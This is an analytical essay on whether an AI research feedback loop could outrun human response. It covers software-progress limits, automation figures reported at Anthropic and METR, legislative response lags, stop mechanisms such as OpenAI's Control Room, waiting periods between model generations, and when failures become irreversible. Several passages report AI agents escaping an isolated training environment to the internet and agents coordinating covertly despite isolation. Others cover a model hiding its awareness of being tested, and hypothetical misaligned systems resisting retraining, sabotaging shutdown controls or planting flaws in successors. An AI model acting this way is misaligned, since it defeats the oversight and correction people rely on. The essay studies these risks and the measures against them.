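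Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab answered Davidson in a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He separates improvements that help at any scale from those that help only when a model uses a lot of computing. On a small version of the language model GPT-2, three improvements of the first kind together had the same effect as 3.5 times more computing. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched the effect of 10 to 50 times more computing, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that about 99 per cent of the historical gains came from improvements that depend on scale. He adds that the "small" experiments in Davidson's argument may now use hundreds of top-end chips.

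His evidence for that 99 per cent is thin, because nearly all the large gains he found came from the transformer and its descendants. He also left out the training companies do after a model has learned from its main body of text, which often involves smaller models and many more experiments. The transformer's history is mixed evidence. Its full value appeared only at large scale, but in 2017 its inventors beat the best translation systems with a model that took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

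Testing ideas at large scale does not necessarily require an ever-growing stock of chips. A company with today's data centres could run tests far larger than the ones that first showed the transformer's promise, but not very many at once, so its AI researchers would have to choose well which ideas to test. The less they could learn from small experiments, the more the pace of progress would depend on buying chips, and therefore on the slower feedback loops of the chip industry.

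### Training time and data

Training a large model takes three months or more. This wait makes a true singularity very unlikely, but better software can shorten it. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train a model like its last one in nine days instead of three months. It can also split the gain between speed and scale, training a model with three times as much effective computing in a little under a month. Companies have mostly preferred larger models to shorter runs, but a company racing to improve its AI researchers might prefer shorter runs.

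Data could be a harder limit if the best improvements come from new human writing or from measurements of the physical world, because adding more AI researchers would not produce either much faster. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make their own practice problems and check the answers automatically. Judgement about research is harder to practise this way, because a scientist may need a year to learn whether a project was worth starting. A shortage of data might therefore leave AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others, including some that matter for improving AI.

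### Harder ideas and work only people can do

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues against what he calls the growth assumption, that self-improving systems would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate over a sustained period. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do, as in chess.

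The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of density, well above the one required for a feedback loop, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale, as Ord showed with chess ratings. But Thorstad is still right to ask for evidence, because the estimates of r for AI software are too close to 1 to tell whether acceleration would last.

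Tasks that AI can't do slow research in a different way, because the rest of the work has to wait for people to finish them. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how quickly AI might take over these tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Given how task lengths are distributed, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people.

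If people now did half of all AI research, their share would fall to 20 per cent after one doubling of AI time horizons, 8 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three. At the recent pace, three doublings would take about 13 months. But less than half of the growth in time horizons came from better software, and the rest came from more computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, three doublings would take about 28 months. The calculation also assumes that the length of a task is what makes it hard for AI. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist only an afternoon, but a model that can write software for days may still fail at it.

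In this model, people's share of the work never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. More importantly, the model leaves out experimental computing, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He found that both conditions for an explosion held in 49 per cent of random draws, but this result does not account for whether the experiments could keep up. It also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress in efficiency, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

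A related claim is that new insights have to come one after another, so a million researchers cannot have them a million times faster. Computer scientists call the general point Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of extra workers can make the whole job more than ten times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this to people directing AI agents. An agent can infer what its user wants when a decision is routine, but a person has to make the novel decisions. In Liang's simulations, a much better agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a project twice as large still took twice as much human effort.

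As Liang acknowledges, that result follows almost directly from assuming that a constant share of decisions needs a person. It fails if agents can learn during a project, and the model does not cover AI systems that pursue goals of their own. When insights must come one after another, extra copies of an AI also help less than faster thinking does. An AI that thinks thirty times as fast as a person might need a day for an insight that takes the person a month of thought, but thinking faster will hardly help if each insight depends on the result of an experiment that takes a month to run.

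### Which limits would stop an explosion

Some of these limits could keep software progress from accelerating at all, while others would only delay it.

| Limit | It would stop a software explosion if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Researchers cannot make up for a shortage of large experiments | Acceleration starts more slowly or ends sooner |
| Harder ideas | r is below 1 and stays there | Each doubling still takes less time than the last |
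| Work only people can do | People's share stops shrinking, or shrinks too slowly | Acceleration waits until AI learns the missing skills |
| Data | Essential data can come only from people or slow physical measurements | Progress is uneven across fields |
| Training time | It cannot do so alone, unless gains per generation dwindle | Each generation has a minimum length |

A limit on the speed-up gives people enough time to respond only if it takes effect before progress becomes too fast for them. With σ at 0.83, software progress would eventually reach a ceiling of 32 times today's speed, at which a decade of progress would take less than four months.

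### What AI does inside a laboratory

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far automation has gone. Its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this measure, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

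*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the degree of automation on a scale proposed by Epoch AI. Claude led 26 per cent of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

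Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time, so the figure measures roughly how much of the staff's work Claude now leads, not how much faster the company is improving its models. If staff had to do their tasks in sequence, Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly, and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 35 per cent faster. The rise since February may also exaggerate the change, because many tasks could have moved from just below the required level to just above it. Outsiders can't check this, since Anthropic has not published the task list or the individual grades, and its own model did the grading.

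Staff estimates suggest a larger effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below the poll's median. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects.

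Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, nevertheless infers from the eightfold rise in code that the staff's work other than coding was not a strict bottleneck. If that work made up half of the total and strictly limited the rest, no coding tool could more than double their useful output of code. Others at METR disagree. Engineers might be writing code to try many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

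Even a fourfold gain in staff output would not mean fourfold progress, since researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it saw, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a lower guess, that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. The two figures differ mostly because of the same dispute over computing and labour, which no published measurement has settled.

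### How much faster progress has become

To measure the pace of progress, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, ending in October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

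The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models might be less tuned to the benchmarks than its competitors' models.

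METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. Faster growth in the scale of training did not explain the acceleration, but other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact work on training models.

Progress has sped up this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to models that reason step by step and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. At the time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A good new method can therefore double the pace of progress. Evidence of a feedback loop would require the pace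 to keep rising as AI took over more of the work.

Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so METR may have seen better evidence than it could publish. In a commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it to mean that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

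### Tests of research ability

AI systems do best when someone else has defined the problem and how to score it. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI, without breaking the program. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for a cumulative 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

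The agents designed all of their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will speed up safety work along with everything else, although people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers.

Anthropic reports that its models remain well behind people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. People are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. The company is unsure whether today's training methods can produce such judgement.

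Anthropic argues that progress could accelerate even without new ideas as important as the transformer. Such ideas arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does that work, each researcher can direct far more of it. Josephson's survey is evidence against this view, since nearly all the large gains he found came from the transformer and its descendants. If he is right, the rare ideas contribute more to progress than the steady work between them.

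Models are getting better at smaller research decisions, however. Anthropic took 129 moments from working sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed its models only what had happened before the mistake, and asked for the next step. A separate model, which was shown how each session ended, compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so the scores do not show that the models have better judgement than its researchers.

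## How long human response takes and how it could be shortened

The second premise of the argument is that human response has a lag, and that this lag cannot shrink to match very fast progress. METR's team needed eleven weeks to make a rough estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. If capability had been doubling every two months, it would have multiplied by almost two and a half while they worked. Measuring the pace of progress is only an early step in responding to it.

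### The stages of a response

To deal with a new danger, people have to detect it, understand its cause, agree on a remedy, formally approve it, carry it out and check that it worked. They sometimes skip a stage, as when the Comet's operators modified the aircraft before anyone knew the cause of the first crash.

A company can act within hours if the problem is simple and it owns the machines. Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from an isolated training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Laws take much longer, and the European Union's AI Act is a useful example because its later stages have dates.

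| Stage | Steps of the AI Act | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | From the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to a political agreement in December 2023 | 32 months |
| Deciding | From the agreement to the law's entry into force in August 2024 | 8 months |
| Acting | From entry into force to the start of the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 | 24 months |
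| Checking | From then until the deadline for the first full evaluation in August 2029 | 36 months |

The Act will also be difficult to amend, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. Counting from 2021 makes the response to today's AI look slower than it was, because the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers worked out most of those rules after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and enforcement came 45 months after that release. The next law might take longer, because lawmakers added these rules to a bill that was already well under way.

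### Growth during the lag

If capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during a response lag by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

During a 24-month lag in human response, capability grows fourfold if it doubles every year and 4,096-fold (twelve doublings) if it doubles every two months.

| Response lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.7 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
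| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 9.5 | 64 |
| 24 months | 4 | 90 | 4,096 |
| 45 months | 13 | 4,600 | 6 million |

The middle column uses an estimate from *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026). The computing power available to AI companies has doubled about every seven months, and better methods have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Together these trends double "effective computing" every 3.7 months. Effective computing measures what goes into AI systems, and ninety times as much of it does not make a system ninety times as able or as dangerous. The factor does indicate how out of date a countermeasure may be when it takes effect, because officials design it for the systems that first alarmed them, but it has to work on the systems that exist by then.

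Halving the response lag reduces the factor by which capability grows during the lag to its square root. If capability doubles every two months, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 reduces that growth from 4,096-fold to 64-fold. Doubling the doubling time has the same effect, so slowing the technology can help as much as responding faster. Shortening only the quick stages helps much less. If detecting and understanding take four of the 24 months and AI does both instantly, capability still grows 1,024-fold in the remaining 20.

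The formula is too optimistic if each doubling comes sooner than the last. Chan and colleagues' scenario starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and software quality grows about 13-fold over a twelve-month lag. It would grow about 6-fold if the doubling time stayed fixed.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the changes between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four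 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and riskier course.

If human thought sped up as much as technology, the same history would happen faster. To illustrate technology speeding up while human thought does not, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology developing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect AI to speed up some activities much more than others. Mathematics and computer science could move very quickly, since researchers can make progress by reasoning and simulation. Drug development and particle physics depend on slow or expensive experiments, and political decisions depend on people who need time to think and on institutions with fixed schedules.

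Much political delay is only waiting, so human decision-making does not have the fixed speed it is given in the thought experiment. A bill may sit for months because a committee is busy with something else. But governments do not always need years to act. On 20 September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and the president signed the law on 3 October. Congress moved quickly partly because everybody could see the markets falling, and partly because it was authorising money, which required no new treaty, factory or scientific trial.

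In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison fits some delays better than others. American voters choose a president every four years, so a twelve-month transition might begin and end without their having a say in it. Treaties are slow partly because each government wants proof that the others are complying. CFG points out that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what software is running inside.

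Tests and trials can take a long time because harm takes time to appear. A trial that follows patients for a month cannot find a side effect that develops after a year. Similarly, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes compulsory testing periods for AI, observes that more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model remembers earlier work. Testing may therefore take longer just as AI progress gets faster.

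Trust also takes time to earn, because people usually come to rely on an inspector or adviser after seeing a long run of good judgements. Trusting an AI system at once would be faster, but a legislature that passed within an hour whatever an AI had drafted would give up most of the deliberation that makes a legislature worth having.

### Human readers and AI output

People also have to notice the danger before they can respond. Lermen estimates how much work people would have to review if AI did the research. Ten thousand AI researchers, each producing a thousand tokens a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the output. Reading everything would take about ten million people. If the number of AI researchers grows at the same rate as the world's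 computing power, after four years a thousand people could read only about a millionth of the output.

These numbers are rough. A thousand tokens a second is fast for each AI, and the estimate assumes there are enough chips to run the experiments too. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues' figure for OpenAI's total capacity is ten times Lermen's. The gap is so large that errors of this size hardly matter.

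Reviewers do not need to read everything, just as a head of department does not read every laboratory note. They can take samples instead. Suppose a day's research produces a million transcripts and people read a hundred of them at random. If a bad habit shows up in 5 per cent of the transcripts, the readers are almost certain to see it. Sampling is much less useful for finding a rare act of sabotage. If only ten of the million transcripts show it, the readers have about one chance in a thousand of seeing it.

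To catch rare events, companies can have AI monitors read everything and pass suspicious cases to people. Safety then depends on the monitors and on whether the models' written reasoning reveals what they are doing. Lermen cites tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that used tools to examine the model's internal activity. The tools found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested in 29 per cent of transcripts, but the model mentioned this in only about 1 per cent. A monitor that read only the text would have missed nearly all of these cases.

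### Rules and stops prepared in advance

Some stages of a response can take place before a problem arises. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans now for a loss of control, a sudden loss of jobs or an international crisis. If officials have already agreed what they will do and who can order it, they can go almost directly from detecting a problem to acting on it.

People may disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold for action. OpenAI has voluntarily promised to halt development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model could reach this level by devising and carrying out a wholly new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. METR had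 a similar doubt about Anthropic's July models. When experts dispute whether a threshold applies, people still have to go through the slow process of reaching agreement that the rule was meant to avoid.

One way to shorten the response is to make stopping the default. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026, under which staff halt the process that caused a security alert if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Most rules instead let the work continue while staff are undecided.

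OpenAI can also stop a model quickly once the decision to intervene has been made. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system of that name tracks the jobs that run models for its research and can halt their output within 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system blocks all requests for output until it is working again.

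OpenAI applies these controls to all its frontier research jobs. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that work now also halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. In an earlier accident of this kind, an agent stayed online for two and a half hours. Stock exchanges have long used similar automatic halts when prices fall too fast for traders to think.

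These measures show that the last steps of a response can shrink from hours to seconds, which contradicts the second premise if that premise means that no part of the response can keep up with AI. But the 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitor gives the order, while the agent's two and a half hours include any time that passed before the order. Stopping quickly doesn't help if nobody sees the need to stop. If AI researchers introduced a subtle flaw into their successor and it passed every test, the company would have no reason to stop anything.

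Control Room also works only on jobs that need its permission, so it could not stop a stolen copy of a model running on someone else's computers. After a successful stop, people still have to find and fix what went wrong. A company can keep its systems off in the meantime, as OpenAI did for up to two weeks at a time in 2026, but each week costs it money and gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

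### AI on the side of the defence

AI could also do much of the responding. In cybersecurity, as Chan and colleagues note, attackers and defenders both work mainly with software, so AI might speed them up equally. Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI could help to design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would then spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture, transport and administer the vaccine. Defenders would be even worse off if models that could design viruses arrived before companies had good safeguards against misuse.

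Officials could use AI to draft rules, predict their effects and look for loopholes. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments start learning now how to do this safely. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that very capable AI advisers might help a great deal, but they argue that some decisions can't wait for them because some dangers will come before such advisers exist. Some agreements are also possible only early on. For example, rivals may accept a promise to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner has little reason to offer one afterwards.

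If the danger comes from AI itself, AI may be least reliable for the work where people most need its help. Lermen argues that AI will speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Coding ability is easy to score because a program either passes its tests or fails them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best scores rose from around 20 per cent in 2024 to more than 85 per cent by early 2026. It is much harder to score whether a model would stay honest if it thought nobody was watching, and a capable model might behave well only during the test.

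An Anthropic experiment in which AI agents outperformed two human safety researchers is evidence that AI can help with safety research, but people had given the agents a score to improve. AI will probably help most with faults that people already know how to measure. An AI adviser may also share the faults of the systems it is checking, especially if the same company trained them all the same way.

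### A minimum wait between generations

Governments could also lengthen the time that each doubling takes. Chan and colleagues suggest a limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Companies might also have to meet safety conditions before each further step, host outside auditors permanently in their laboratories, and run automated research on isolated networks. Officials would need to be able to pause particular research jobs in a data centre and check whether companies and other countries are keeping any agreement.

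In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks would have time to keep up. In November, he outlined a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

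Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop later ones. This sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out a mathematical singularity while the rule holds. The table shows roughly how many generations fit into a 24-month response lag.

| Compulsory wait | Generations in 24 months if every other step is instant | Generations in 24 months if training takes three months |
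|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 8 |
| 14 days | 52 | 7 |
| 60 days | 12 | 5 |
| 90 days | 8 | 4 |
| 9 months | 3 | 2 |

If each generation doubles capability, a 60-day wait would still allow twelve doublings, or a 4,096-fold increase, in the extreme case where everything else is instant. If training takes three months, the wait would reduce the increase from 256-fold to about 32-fold. However, a company that can release fewer generations may try to improve each one more, and a wait doesn't limit the size of those improvements. To do that, governments would need something like Chan and colleagues' limit on capability growth itself.

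A waiting period also needs a starting date that companies can't manipulate. annawang suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over, though it could keep training the model. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early for a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newer one might counter. annawang also mentions a more drastic version, the nine-month wait in the table, which comes from a research group called the AI Futures Project.

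A waiting period before each new model is used might delay AI progress as a whole only slightly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which would be only slightly less able than the new one. Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with Amodei's hope in September that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

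The result depends on one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reasoning behind it is convincing. A wait of this length would be more useful for testing than for postponement. Each model would undergo two or three months of tests before it could influence its successors. Near the end of an explosion, when a generation might otherwise last only days, the wait could allow some human checks instead of none.

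Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It may lengthen this wait later, and it has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though that number doesn't indicate how serious the issues were.

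The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that an explosion might run through six more generations of Anthropic's models, in which case the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks. He had earlier compared the race to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car.

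### Rivals and vested interests

A company that waits while others don't will fall behind. Suppose two equally advanced companies each need three months to train a model, and one of them also waits 60 days before using it for research. After fifteen months, the company that doesn't wait has completed five generations and the other has completed three. If each generation doubles capability, the first company's model is four times as capable. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the company that waits could keep working with its older model. Still, the pressure to keep up makes a voluntary wait of 14 days easier to understand. Only a rule that binds all the leading companies would remove this pressure.

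An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei accepts that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, and gives this as one reason to reject a pause. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei responds to the objection about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter controls on chips.

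David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competition. Large companies can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than small ones. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. But a wait that applies only to the most advanced models would mainly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give their competitors time to catch up. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. A company seeking protection would more naturally oppose both.

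Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the plan fails for a different reason. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent systems safe. Nobody has done it, so there is no past case to base an estimate on.

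## What would make a failure irreversible

A late response can still help if people can recover from the damage. The argument's third premise is that people could not recover from some failures of very capable AI, however well they responded afterwards. People call a failure "irreversible" for several reasons, and only some of them support this premise.

### Deaths, costs and lost means of repair

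Every fatal accident does harm that nobody can undo, so such harm cannot be what sets AI apart. The Comet crashes killed 56 people, but engineers could still ground the fleet, find the fault and build a better aeroplane.

Other situations could be reversed, but only at great expense. A government that replaced its tax officials with AI could in principle hire and train people again. After ten years, though, few people would remember how to do the work, and ministers might prefer to put up with a bad system. They would still have the choice, and a big enough scandal could change their minds.

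A failure is irreversible in the sense the third premise requires if it removes the means of repair. In November 1982 NASA sent new software to protect the ageing battery of Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive commands, including one that would have corrected the mistake. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) uses this example to show that a repair system can itself break.

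Human extinction would be the extreme case, but a failure can be irreversible without killing anyone. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Europe, for example, recovered from the Black Death, which killed about a third of its people. They call a disaster existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Besides extinction, this includes AI systems permanently taking power from people, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

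Whether a failure is irreversible also depends on who has lost the means to recover. Yudkowsky gives the example of France, which spent years building the Maginot Line and fell in 1940 when German troops came through the Ardennes faster than French commanders had thought possible. France had no second chance to place its forts, but Allied armies freed the country four years later because the failure had not disarmed Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States. A failure is irreversible for humanity only if nobody anywhere can repair the damage, and few historical disasters come close to that.

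### Systems that outmatch the people correcting them

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals that its developers did not intend, could be harder to correct than a faulty car, which its maker can recall. Retraining would stop the system from pursuing those goals, so it would have a reason to behave well until it could prevent retraining, for example by copying itself to other computers and sabotaging the controls that could shut it down.

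People would lose the ability to correct the failure only if AI systems gained a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to override everyone else. Without that lead, staff could still cut the power to a model that resists. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines how AI systems might gain such a lead.

The simplest possibility is that a single AI could take over without help. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system. But they might need other AIs to do so, since perhaps only a superhuman defender could stop a superhuman hacker. If the defenders joined the hacker, they could take over together even if none of them could alone. Developers could try to stop the AIs from communicating privately, but this is difficult even now. Chan and colleagues describe an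 incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents tasks to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents set up a makeshift message board and used it to coordinate.

AI systems might not need to cooperate to overwhelm the human response. Suppose one escapes from a laboratory, and later another escapes in a different country without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. If they are only a few days apart, the two together may be too much to handle. Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster could lead many systems to try to seize power at about the same time, because each would have a better chance of succeeding. How far apart the escapes need to be depends on the response lag. A government that can deal with an escape in a month could handle two that are six months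 apart one at a time, but a government that needs a year would have to deal with both at once.

### Flaws passed on to every successor

In a feedback loop, a flaw in one system could spread to all later ones. The AI systems doing the research would write their successor's training code, prepare its data and design many of its tests. A misaligned system could use this work to pass its own goals to the successor, which could do the same for the next generation. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

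A person could also start such a chain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a chief executive who has replaced the company's staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. No other human needs to know. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next, until an army buys robots that have it. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but these experiments don't show that the goal would survive many generations of training.

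More generations also give auditors more chances to find the flaw, provided that the checks remain good. If auditors have a 20 per cent chance of finding it in each generation, there is only a 17 per cent chance that it is still hidden after eight. But if the flawed systems help to design the checks, and the auditors' chance of success halves with every generation, the flaw has a 65 per cent chance of staying hidden through eight generations and almost the same chance of staying hidden through eighty.

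A company that finds an inherited flaw can reverse it by returning to an older model and starting again, although it will lose the progress it has made since, and its rivals may overtake it. The flaw becomes permanent if nobody can tell which older models are sound, or if the flawed systems already control something that people cannot take back, such as an army.

### A short lead that becomes decisive

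A failure could also become permanent even if every AI system obeys its instructions. A small group of people could get much better AI than everyone else and use it to take power.

Suppose two companies are following the same path, one three months behind the other. When the leader fully automates its research, its pace rises tenfold. The rival does the same three months later. The table shows how far each company is from the point of full automation, in months of progress at the ordinary pace.

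| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
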